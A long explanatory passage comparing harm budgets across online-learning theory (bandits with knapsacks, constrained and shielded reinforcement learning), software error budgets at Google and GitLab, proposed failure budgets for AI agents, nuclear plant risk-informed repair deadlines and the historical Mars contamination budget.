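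Because the model puts charges on a scale from 0 to 1, B is the number of maximum-sized charges that fit in the budget. If full mode causes exactly 0.02 units of harm every time, 500 such charges fit, and the formula gives a regret of about 79 out of an achievable benefit of 667. If full mode instead has a 2% chance of causing one whole unit, and restricted mode a 0.2% chance, the average harms are the same, but only 10 maximum-sized charges fit, and the formula gives a regret of about 335. That is about half the achievable benefit, and with the logarithmic factors included, the bound would no longer guarantee any benefit.

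With 100 times as many rounds and 100 times the budget, the bound grows only tenfold, so it falls to about 5% of the benefit. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) also shows that a related algorithm, which solves a new linear programme every round, falls short by ε or more in at most about m ÷ ε² rounds, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

### Limits on average and limits on every run

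When harm comes in whole units, the best mix still has an expected harm of exactly 10, but total harm would exceed 10 in about 42% of runs if nobody stopped it. The faulty software update described earlier, with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 harms, also has an expected harm of 10, so both would satisfy a budget that limits only expected harm.

To meet a stricter budget that must hold on every run, the company can stop after the tenth harm. More than half of runs would then end early, and the mix's average benefit would fall from 667 to about 580. The company could recover part of this loss by adjusting the mix to the budget it has left.

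The distinction matters even more when each action affects which options are available later. A Markov decision process models such problems by tracking the state of the world, such as a car's lane and speed. A constrained Markov decision process adds a budget, usually by requiring that the expected total cost stay below a limit. In *Sauté RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues warn that a self-driving car that keeps to its lane only "on average" could cause a catastrophe. They make the remaining budget part of the state. After each action, the algorithm subtracts the harm from the budget and imposes an infinite penalty if the budget falls below zero. Any policy with a finite expected cost must then stay within the budget with probability one. In practice, they use a very large penalty instead of an infinite one, so the guarantee is approximate.

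The remaining budget belongs in the state because the right action depends on it. With 100 rounds and 3 units of harm left, the company in the example should use full mode every time, since that would use only 2 units on average. With 0.2 units left, it should use restricted mode every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) argues that policies that ignore the remaining budget are not sufficient for limits that must hold with probability one. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that such policies can be arbitrarily far from the best, even with one state, two actions and two rounds.

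McMahan and Zhu also criticise the stopping rule in knapsack models. The learner keeps everything it earned before the budget ran out, so it has an incentive to take unsafe actions. The process ends the same way however large the overshoot is, so a learner with almost nothing left faces no extra penalty for a larger one. They propose instead allowing an action only if its largest possible charge fits in the remaining budget. This keeps every run within the limit, but finding the best policy under the rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

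### Pacing and refilling

Elumar and colleagues stop a learner from using up its budget early by requiring that total harm after t rounds never exceed c × t, where c is the limit on average harm per round. In the example, c is 0.01. If full mode causes exactly 0.02 units of harm each time, the company must use restricted mode twice before its first round of full mode. If harm comes in whole units, the company must pass for the first 99 rounds, because one unit of harm before round 100 would break the limit.

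Their algorithm skips any round in which it might break the limit, and uses slightly less of the allowance than it could so that it skips fewer rounds. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the bound on regret includes the factor 1 ÷ δ³, where δ is the smallest gap between c and any action's average charge. With whole-unit harms in the example, δ is 0.008 and the factor is nearly 2 million, so the bound would be informative only over a very long deployment.

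Another way to pace harm is to divide the remaining budget by the number of rounds left, and block any action whose charge is larger than the result. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, builds this rule into a "shield" that checks each action before the system takes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary. In the example with fixed charges, the first threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, so the shield replaces full mode with restricted mode. Each restricted round uses less than its share of the budget, which raises the threshold. After 556 rounds the threshold reaches 0.02, and the company can use full mode for the other 444. The company gets almost exactly the best possible benefit and never exceeds its budget.

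Tomashevskiy tested a version that also becomes stricter in heavy or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, it cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The guarantee requires accurate estimates of each action's harm and a fallback action that always fits under the threshold. If the shield can check only expected harm, an unlucky run can still exceed the budget.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply a safety budget to a single answer from a language model. As the model writes, their system scores the partial text for harm, subtracts the score from the budget, and searches for continuations that leave some budget unused. They prove that a policy that solves this problem exactly is safe with probability one, but a practical search only approximates that solution. In their experiments, 100% of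 answers were safe with Beaver-7B-v3 and 91% with Alpaca-7B.

*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023), by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, studies budgets that actions can refill as well as use up, like stock in a warehouse. Its algorithm passes whenever a budget falls below 1, the most that one round can use up, so the budget never goes negative. If the odds stay the same from round to round, the algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Refilling a harm budget makes sense only if people have recovered from the earlier damage.

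### Where AI harm departs from the model

Algorithms for bandits with knapsacks have strong guarantees because the model assumes that the learner immediately sees how much of the allowance each action uses, that no action uses more than a known maximum, that the probabilities of outcomes never change, and that a harmless action is always available. AI deployment can violate all of these assumptions.

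Harm from AI is often discovered late. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) shows that delay adds essentially no regret to ordinary bandit learning over the long run if the learner knows the expected delay. Delay matters more for a budget, because the harm count has to be up to date when the learner decides whether to stop. For example, the chatbot with a budget of 500 serious harms causes two a day. If each report takes 60 days to arrive, the company records the 500th harm on day 310, when the true total is 620. It could allow for this by stopping at 380 recorded harms, but only if it knew both the delay and the harm rate. Irregular delays are harder to allow for. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out that rare long delays can leave bursts of missing feedback, which affect when an algorithm becomes cautious.

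Some harms are never recorded. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that receive false reports of resource use. These errors distort the learner's estimates, the weights it places on resource use and its decision to stop, so the recorded total can stay within budget while the true total does not. The paper's algorithm limits the true overspend to the total amount of misreporting, but that limit is large if most harm goes unreported.

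Under-reporting also leads the learner to choose the wrong actions. Suppose only one in 20 harms from full mode is reported. Full mode then appears to cause 0.001 units of harm a round, less than restricted mode, while earning more than twice as much. The learner would use full mode almost all the time, recording about 1 unit of harm while actually causing about 20.

The odds also change, because developers update their models and attackers look for new weaknesses. Badanidiyuru and colleagues write that low regret "appears hopeless" if an adversary chooses the rewards and charges. A learner may spend its budget before a much better opportunity arrives, or save it for one that never comes. Bernasconi and colleagues can guarantee only a fraction of what the best single action would have earned with no budget. Without refills, the fraction is the budget per round, or 1% in the example. If passing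 restored 0.1 units each time, it would be 10%. The budget still caps harm when the odds change, as long as charges are bounded and recorded promptly and the learner stops in time, but the learner may earn very little.

That cap depends on being able to stop safely. A chatbot can refuse a request, but the refusal may harm someone who needs urgent medical advice. A system driving a car cannot simply do nothing. If every available action, including stopping, caused at least 0.015 units of harm a round, the learner would use up a budget of 10 by round 667 whatever it did, and the harm would continue afterwards.

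### One very large harm

The most serious failure comes from harms that are large compared with the budget. Suppose the company adds a mode in which each round earns 1 but has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 0.1 per round, five times that of full mode. Yet in 99% of 1,000-round runs, the learner would observe maximum earnings and no harm from this mode, so it would use it almost all the time. In the other 1% of runs, a single round would cause at least a thousand times the harm the budget allows, and the process would stop only afterwards.

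A better learning algorithm would not solve this. If the maximum charge is 10,000 units, the budget is only a thousandth of that charge, and the regret bound is larger than the whole achievable benefit. The matching lower bound means that every algorithm can do badly in such conditions. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) notes that even the lower bound on regret becomes infinite if there is no limit on how extreme the outcomes can be. McMahan and Zhu's rule would keep the company within its budget by forbidding the new mode, but the company would have to know the worst case beforehand. If every useful action had some tiny chance of a catastrophe, the rule would forbid them all, which is the same difficulty that Jackson and Smith raised for absolute moral rules.

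Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the usual goal of making average regret per round approach zero, because it assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. Even a small average chance of catastrophe per round makes a catastrophe almost certain over enough rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it overall, and aim to bring that close to the chance for a human or other mentor whom the learner can ask for help.

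*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But the learner can ask less often over time if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) follows the same approach, with an agent that acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so neither protects against dangers the mentor would also miss.

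## Error budgets in software operations and for AI agents

Engineers who run online services also work within a limited allowance for failure, but manage it with a few written rules instead of a learning algorithm. The practice comes from Google, which calls it site reliability engineering.

### From a target to a budget

A service level indicator measures one aspect of a service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that measure over a set period. The error budget is one minus the SLO, so a target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. That allows about 43 minutes of complete failure over 30 days, or 1,000 failed requests out of a million.

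If traffic doubles, the service is allowed to fail 2,000 requests instead of 1,000. A budget measured in minutes stays at 43, but each minute of downtime now affects twice as many requests. An error budget is therefore a rate limit in the sense used earlier, with the window and exhaustion rule of a harm budget.

Google's engineers wanted the error budget to settle an old dispute between developers and operations teams. According to *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), developers want to release new features as fast as possible, while operations teams protect stability by rejecting changes, so each side obstructs the other. With an error budget, both sides agree in advance on how much failure to allow. Developers can take risks while some of the budget remains, and everyone works on stability once it runs out. The reliability target stays below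 100% because most users cannot tell 99.9% from perfection, and because a 100% target would rule out any change to the service.

Google even uses up leftover error budget on purpose, which nobody would do with a harm budget because it would mean causing harm deliberately. Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate, failed so rarely that teams built systems that could not work without it. If real failures have not brought Chubby's availability down to its target in a given quarter, reliability engineers now switch it off for a while.

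### Burn rate

Burn rate is how fast a service is using its budget, relative to the speed that would use it up exactly at the end of the window. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives these figures for a 99.9% target over 30 days.

| Share of requests that fail | Burn rate | How long the budget lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (exactly on target) | 1 | The full 30 days |
| 0.2% | 2 | Half the window, or 15 days |
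| 1% | 10 | A tenth of the window, or 3 days |
| 100% (complete outage) | 1,000 | About 43 minutes |

Google recommends basing alarms on how much of the error budget a problem has used. An alarm that goes off whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes could sound 144 times a day at a service that is meeting its target. Under Google's scheme, an engineer gets an urgent call if 2% of the budget is used in one hour or 5% in six hours, and a routine ticket if 10% is used in three days. The burn rate is how fast the budget is being used, relative to the pace that would use it up in exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. Using 2% in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4, and the other two thresholds correspond to burn rates of 6 and 1. Each alarm also checks a second period, one-twelfth as long, so that it stops soon after the failures do.

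Burn rates are less useful when failures are rare. If a service receives ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and produces an hourly burn rate of 100. The chatbot with a budget of 500 serious harms a year has the same problem. At two harms a day, its burn rate is about 1.5, which is consistent with the budget running out on day 250. But a single harm produces an hourly burn rate of 17.5, enough to set off Google's most urgent alarm, although it uses only 0.2% of the budget.

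Very strict targets also leave too little time to respond. With a 99.999% availability target, a complete outage uses up the monthly budget in 26 seconds, before most alarms could reach anyone. Google addresses this by releasing each change to 1% of users first, so that a change that breaks everything takes 43 minutes to use up the same budget.

### Google's example policy

The budget has no effect without a written policy on what happens when it is overspent. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) is a template from Google for a mobile game whose developers release new server code every day. Its stated aims are to protect customers from repeated failures and to balance reliability against new features, and it is explicitly not a punishment.

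If the service met its target over the preceding four weeks, releases continue as normal. If it exceeded its error budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of bug, until the service is back within the target. Because the four-week window moves forward each day, one very bad outage can stop releases for up to four weeks.

When a service exceeds its error budget, the cause determines whether developers must also put reliability work ahead of new features. They must do so if their own bug or mistake was the cause, if a review finds a way to make the service less dependent on another one, or if someone wrongly left out errors that would have made the service miss its target. They may keep working on features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, traffic from testers, or errors that affected no users. They may also do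 so if another team's service was the cause, but only if that team has frozen its own releases.

If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (200 of 1,000 allowed failures), the team must write a review of what went wrong. The review must include at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the next quarter's plan must include top-priority work on it. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or what the policy requires.

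The game stays online during the freeze. Freezing changes makes sense for ordinary software because, by Thurgood's estimate, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. The chatbot in the earlier example would keep causing two serious harms a day during a freeze, and the freeze would delay a safer replacement unless the policy exempted it.

### Looser rules at Google and GitLab

Google has also published a more lenient policy. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, set out four steps:

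1. An automatic alert warns reliability engineers that the service may miss its target.
2. The engineers decide that they need help and call in the developers.
3. The 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause, so the engineers block releases and ask for more help.
4. The 90-day budget has run out and the cause is still unknown, so they ask executives to move more developers to reliability work.

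Suppose routine errors have already used half of a service's 30-day error budget when another team's faulty update makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That failure uses about another 70% of the budget, so the service has exceeded it. Thurgood's policy would halt releases, while Tipton and Bramley's would let them continue if the engineers know the cause and judge it unlikely to recur. Tipton and Bramley say their policy favours speed of development.

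Their policy also reacts slowly to a small, persistent fault. In another of their scenarios, 0.15% of requests fail instead of the permitted 0.1%, and nobody can find the cause. Releases continue for 20 days before the 30-day budget runs out. By then, it is no longer practical to undo two weeks of daily updates. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as the standard response to a series of bad releases, but also as a last resort. In the talk *Using SLOs and Error Budgets to Optimize for Reliability*, Whitaker, a Google manager, advises freezing only the products that need it.

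GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and building software, assigns each web request and background job to a feature and makes a team responsible for each feature. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95%, which allows each team about 20 minutes of failure every 28 days. GitLab converts the share of a team's operations that fail or run too slowly into minutes, so a team with a 0.1% failure rate has used 40 minutes, twice its budget.

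Every team gets the full 20 minutes, whatever its size. This works because the budget is a rate, and if no team's failure rate exceeds 0.05%, the platform's overall rate cannot exceed it either. A fixed total, such as 500 harms, would have to be divided among the teams.

A GitLab team that exceeds its error budget must prioritize reliability over new features. After three consecutive months over budget, it may face further restrictions. Managers can grant temporary exceptions, including for an important business goal that does not directly affect reliability. One team has a temporary target of 99.79%, which gives it a budget of about 85 minutes. GitLab also raised its time limit for requests to five seconds after deciding that the original limit did not suit every feature. The new limit may well be a better measure of what bothers users, but it also lowers recorded budget use without making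 anything faster.

### Whether teams obey the freeze

There is little evidence on how often teams stop releasing when their budget runs out. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals, of whom 46% used SLOs. Among SLO users who answered the question, 90% said they took some action after missing a target. The most common response, chosen by 73%, was internal action without disciplining anyone, a category that could include both a full release freeze and a meeting. Only 12% said that overspending an error budget led them to review their targets, and 12% had set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no budget.

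Adoption may have grown since then. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that 89% of its respondents use SLOs, though it surveyed a different group and the figure does not cover freezes. *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, based on informal inquiries by the engineer ericmustin, reports that the most common complaint was that "SLOs were adopted and nobody cared". In particular, product managers had not agreed on when reliability should come before new features.

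Error budgets clearly help some companies decide what to work on. There is much less evidence that a budget will stop a company from releasing something it badly wants to release, and most freezes under these budgets delay releases by only a few weeks. An AI company that had to hold back a new model would have far more reason to look for an exception.

### Proposals for AI agents

Engineers have begun to adapt these methods to AI agents, but have not agreed on what to measure. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposes a language for writing service agreements for agents and notes that there is no agreed model of agent quality. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists how much uncertainty such an agreement should tolerate as an open research question.

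Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend the error budget from failed requests to bad decisions. They set the budget as

B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where N is the number of decisions the agents make. An invented action, a breach of policy, an action outside the agent's permitted scope and a cost overrun all count against it, as do ordinary failures. With a target of 99.9% and a million decisions a month, the agents may make 1,000 bad ones.

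The agents' autonomy then depends on how much of the budget remains. While plenty is left, the company lets them do more without approval. As the budget shrinks, the company sends more decisions to human reviewers, and when the budget runs out, it stops expanding the agents' autonomy. For AI, this is a better response to a spent budget than a release freeze because it changes what the existing system may do.

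Telukunta and colleagues require only that autonomy never rise as the budget falls. They don't say how fast autonomy should fall or whether agents must ever stop. As with any limit on a rate, a company could enlarge the budget by giving its agents more easy work. A shrinking budget could also send human reviewers more cases than they have time to check. If 5% of a million monthly decisions needed approval, people would have to check 50,000. Telukunta and colleagues also argue that people cannot oversee large numbers of agents without automated help.

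Nobody has published a test of the CASE budget. In three studies, Telukunta and colleagues used public information to classify 62 agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments, but they did not measure whether linking autonomy to a budget reduces bad decisions. All 35 deployments fell into the lowest of the framework's five maturity levels, while autonomy that varies with an error budget belongs to the highest. The researchers say they have run the framework's mechanisms at large companies, but they give no results for the budget.

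Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, combines error budgets with limits on money and human attention. Before a coding agent starts, a control system would choose the plan with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention,

among the plans that satisfy the company's security rules and SLOs. The weights λ, μ and ν work like the shadow prices described earlier, but the company chooses them instead of deriving them from the size of a budget. A low μ would therefore make risky plans look attractive even when little of the error budget remained. Bhati labels the idea a proposal that still needs validation.

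The failure budget in *Evaluation Blindness* gives more weight to serious failures. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The limit per 1,000 requests is 1 for critical decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A system is "healthy" below 50% of its limit, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, at "warning" from 80% to 100%, and in breach above 100%.

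The paper's worked example contains an error. In it, a bank's credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, a weighted total of 5. That works out to 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the limit.

| System | Requests | Weighted failures | Limit per 1,000 | Published result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 100,000 | 5 | 1 | 50%, warning | 5%, healthy |
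| Customer chatbot | 500,000 | 4 | 5 | 0.16%, healthy | 0.16%, healthy |
| Internal search | 50,000 | 0 | 20 | 0%, healthy | 0%, healthy |

Even the published 50% would count only as elevated, which is below the warning level. The mistake matters because the example is meant to show that two serious failures in a sensitive system are enough to raise concern. Under the formula, the credit system would reach the warning level only after 27 critical failures in a month and breach its limit at 34.

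*Evaluation Blindness* includes code for calculating the budget, but it reports no trial of the budget and tests only its scheme for classifying failures. A second engineer put all 20 incidents in the same categories as the author. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the budget's limits are sensible.

### Downtime compared with harm from AI

Downtime is easy to budget for because engineers usually notice it quickly, one failed request is much like another, most users can try again later, and dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. An error budget is also reasonable for some AI work, where failures are similar. If a coding agent writes a faulty change and automated tests catch it before release, the company sees the failure, discards the change and bears the loss itself.

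Many other AI failures are much harder to see. When a web request fails, the server usually returns an error code, which GitLab can count automatically. But when Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, the system had delivered an answer as normal. In *Evaluation Blindness*, 19 of 36 publicly documented failures set off no alarm and came to light only through audits, manual reviews or complaints. These included 8 of the 13 failures involving safety or legal compliance, but none of the four infrastructure failures. The sample is small and consists mostly of severe cases, but it also leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. If a budget counts only the failures that monitoring detects, poor monitoring could make it look as though less of the budget has been used.

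Harms from AI also differ far more in severity than failed requests do. The CASE budget counts a small cost overrun and a serious policy breach equally. The weights in *Evaluation Blindness* are an improvement, but a critical failure still counts only six times as much as a low-severity one. If a wrong triage decision that kills a patient is classed as critical, six low-severity errors would use as much of the budget as a death. The limit for medical triage would allow 333 critical failures per million requests.

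Whether harm can be reversed depends on what the AI does. A company can refund a wrong booking but cannot recall private data an agent has sent to a stranger. Ordinary software can cause lasting harm too. Errors in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. An error budget with a four-week window would have stopped counting each error long before its victim cleared their name.

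Finally, error budgets rely on customers to punish a company that sets its target too low. McCoy and Forsgren advise setting the target at the point where users become unhappy, because unhappy users leave and the company loses revenue. But a loan applicant can't choose which model the bank uses. In an AI-written scam, the scammer is the customer and is satisfied with the model, while the victim may never have used it.

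## Budgets of estimated probability: nuclear plants and missions to Mars

Many American nuclear plants budget the estimated probability of an accident, because an error budget counts failures only after they happen, and the first meltdown would already be a disaster. When safety equipment breaks, operators estimate the extra accident risk and add it up day by day. If the total reaches a limit before workers finish the repair, operators must shut down the reactor.

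Space agencies once had a similar budget for the risk of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth, but they gave it up in 1984.

### Estimating the risk of a meltdown

The nuclear budget starts from core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that melt a significant amount of fuel. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how separate failures can combine to cause an accident.

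In a much simplified example, a nuclear plant's only danger is losing the electricity that runs its cooling pumps. Outside power fails once in 50 years on average, and the plant has two backup generators that each have an independent 1% chance of failing when needed. The fuel melts only if both generators fail during an outage, so the core damage frequency is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year (one accident in 500,000 years). While one generator is out for repair, the frequency rises to 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Real models cover far more equipment, as well as fires, floods and human error.

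An hour at this higher risk matters much less than a month. Engineers therefore multiply the extra risk by time to get the incremental core damage probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, gives the formula in NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026):

incremental core damage probability = (F − F₀) × t ÷ 8,760,

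where F is the core damage frequency with the equipment out of service, F₀ is the frequency with everything available, t is the duration in hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If the risk changes during the repair, the plant calculates each period separately and adds the results. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial for risk analysts, compares such totals to tanks that fill up over time.

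This is a budget of expected harm, so the plant uses it up even if nothing goes wrong.

### Repair or shut down

Traditionally, a plant has a fixed time to repair each type of safety equipment. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving the newer method, gives the example of a seven-day deadline. A plant that misses it must stop the reactor within six hours and reach cold shutdown within 36.

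With the NRC's approval, a plant may instead calculate a longer deadline, called a risk-informed completion time. The calculation starts from the moment the plant discovers the fault. When the incremental core damage probability reaches 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), or the plant expects it to, the plant must take extra precautions, which can include briefing the operators, working around the clock and postponing other risky jobs. If the plant hasn't restored the equipment by the time the probability reaches 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000), it must start shutting down. A 30-day limit applies however low the calculated risk is.

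| Extra risk per year | Precautions start after | Budget of 10⁻⁵ runs out after | Deadline | Budget used by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 days | 73 days | 30 days | 41% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (one generator out) | 1.8 days | 18 days | 18 days | 100% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 hours | 7.3 days | 7.3 days | 100% |

The backstop sets the deadline whenever the estimated extra risk is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. It is useful because the model may underestimate the risk, and it leaves more room for error when the estimate is lower. At an estimated 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the true risk could be 2.4 times as high and the plant would still be within its budget on day 30. At an estimated 10⁻⁵ a year, the true risk could be 12 times as high.

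The NRC also limits how fast a plant can use the budget. A plant may not voluntarily enter a condition in which its core damage frequency exceeds 10⁻³ a year, even for an hour. Without this ceiling, a plant could run at that level for more than three and a half days before the budget ran out.

A plant is also not allowed to use a calculated deadline when a safety system can no longer do its job at all. If one generator is broken, the other can still supply power, but if both are broken, the plant must follow the original rules, regardless of the risk its model estimates.

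A plant can exceed the ceiling even with one generator still available. Suppose the first generator failed because of contaminated fuel, and the second uses fuel from the same delivery. If the second generator's chance of failure is now 10% instead of 1%, the core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻³ a year, twice the ceiling. A plant that has not ruled out a shared cause by the fixed deadline must either include that possibility in its calculation or take extra precautions, such as protecting the equipment that still works.

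### Resets and repeated repairs

A second fault can bring the deadline forward. Suppose that on day 10 of the generator repair, another component breaks and the extra risk rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The plant has already used 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of its budget, so the remaining 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ will last 3.3 days. The deadline moves from day 18 to day 13. The NRC gives the plant at most 12 hours to recalculate after an unplanned change like this.

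*Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), a draft from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, doesn't let the plant avoid the earlier deadline by restarting the count at each new fault. The count restarts only when the plant has repaired every item past its fixed deadline, or has moved to a state, such as shutdown, in which it doesn't need those items.

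Each separate repair still gets a new budget of 10⁻⁵, so ten in a year could add up to 10⁻⁴. NRC therefore requires plants to add up the risk they incur by operating past the fixed deadlines. The total must stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and the plant's core damage frequency from all causes must stay below 10⁻⁴ a year. In the example, an 18-day generator repair runs 11 days past the seven-day deadline, which uses about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of the yearly allowance of 10⁻⁵. A second such repair in the same year would exceed the allowance. NRC's inspectors check the total over 52 weeks.

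The yearly total also makes the method harder to misuse. When the industry was drafting its guideline, NRC staff worried that plants might abuse the upper limit to stretch planned maintenance. A plant could still do that once, but it would then have little of the yearly total left for a real emergency. Repairs that finish within their fixed deadlines do not count towards the total, however many there are.

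Plants also use incremental core damage probability to plan everyday maintenance, with looser rules on when the count resets. Weglian describes a common colour scale on which work stays "green" below 10⁻⁶, and says a plant might reset the count every week. A plant that used just under 10⁻⁶ every week would stay green all year but accumulate about 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the yearly allowance for extended repairs.

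Other plants set the colours by comparing current risk with the plant's normal risk. In Weglian's example, yellow starts at twice the normal level, orange at ten times and red at 20 times. Weglian objects that this penalises safer plants. Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and a repair adds 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is six times the normal level, which is yellow. If improvements then cut the plant's normal frequency to 10⁻⁵, the same repair takes it to 21 times normal. That is red, a level plants never enter voluntarily, although the total risk during the repair is lower than before.

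Incremental core damage probability avoids this problem because it depends on the added risk, which is the same in both cases. Weglian reports that most American utilities are moving to cumulative measures of this kind. For plants that still want an immediate warning, Weglian suggests setting the yellow threshold at the added risk that would use up a budget of 10⁻⁶ in seven days, about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. This threshold works much like Google's burn-rate alarms.

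### Checking the estimates

Core damage is so rare that experience provides little evidence about whether the estimated frequencies are right. If 100 reactors run for 30 years and each has a true core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, there is a 97% chance that none will suffer core damage. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is still 74%. Three decades without core damage would therefore be weak evidence for the lower figure.

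Engineers can test the parts of the model much more easily than its final result. Plants regularly run their pumps and generators, record how often the machines fail, and put the results into the model. Regulators can also learn from near misses. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC's recent review of its inspection programme looked at emergency reactor shutdowns and events that could have led to a serious accident.

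But good data on each part will not reveal a part that is missing from the model. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), a procedure for inspectors, describes what NRC staff found on voluntary visits to eight sites. They concluded that the plants generally kept their models up to date well enough, but they also found gaps:

- One plant's model assumed that either of two extra diesel generators could supply emergency power alone. The control system actually required both to be running unless operators overrode it, and the model left out the chance that the operators would fail to do so.
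- Another plant had connected the drains of two rooms that housed backup pumps. Its model did not include the failure of the valves that were supposed to stop a flood from spreading between them.
- A third plant had last updated its failure data in 2016. It blamed the delay partly on the work of introducing risk-informed completion times, which depend on those data. It had judged the effect on its core damage frequency to be small but had not checked the effect on its repair deadlines.

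The NRC treated these as possible problems for the plants to investigate, not as violations. But the first two omissions would make a plant look safer than it is.

The NRC argues in its template that most uncertainties have relatively little effect on the risk of extending a deadline, because they tend to affect the estimates with and without the broken equipment similarly. A missing hazard that adds the same amount to both estimates does disappear when the plant subtracts one from the other, but an error that multiplies both estimates also multiplies the difference. If a model understates both frequencies by a factor of three, the difference is also three times too small, and the 18-day deadline should have been six days.

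When the NRC finds that a plant has underestimated its risk, it measures the error in the same unit as the budget, incremental core damage probability. It subtracts the plant's figure from the correct one and grades the difference. Above 10⁻⁶ the finding is normally "white", above 10⁻⁵ "yellow" and above 10⁻⁴ "red", although a plant can get a less severe grade if it took precautions that the calculation left out. For example, if a plant reported 2 × 10⁻⁶ when the true figure was 8 × 10⁻⁶, the difference is 6 × 10⁻⁶, which would be a white finding if the plant had taken no such precautions. If a plant did no calculation, the NRC normally grades the full correct figure.

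### A budget for contaminating Mars

The Mars budget was meant to protect the search for life. If microbes from Earth grew on Mars, scientists might later mistake them for Martian life or find that the microbes had damaged any life already there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, began setting limits on this risk in the 1960s. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) recounts the history.

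In 1964, COSPAR limited the risk from each spacecraft. A lander had to have less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of carrying even one living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of accidentally hitting the planet. In 1969, COSPAR also limited the total probability of contaminating a planet to 10⁻³ over the whole "period of biological exploration", which it took to be 1968 to 1988. Each spacefaring nation received a share of that probability.

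For a single mission, scientists estimated the probability of contamination, P_c, by multiplying six factors:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

- N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that remain after sterilisation.
- P_S is the chance that an organism survives the journey and arrival.
- P_I is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface.
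- P_R is the chance that the organism escapes from the spacecraft into the environment.
- P_g is the chance that it then grows on Mars.

Like any sum of small probabilities, the formula is accurate only when the result is much smaller than 1.

Each mission's share of the budget depended on how many missions people expected. In 1965, Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. Dividing 10⁻³ equally among 90 missions gives each about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Two years later, another study projected only 64 flights by 2000, which would have raised the share to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. That difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about whether microbes could grow on Mars. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of P_g varied by a factor of as much as 10 billion.

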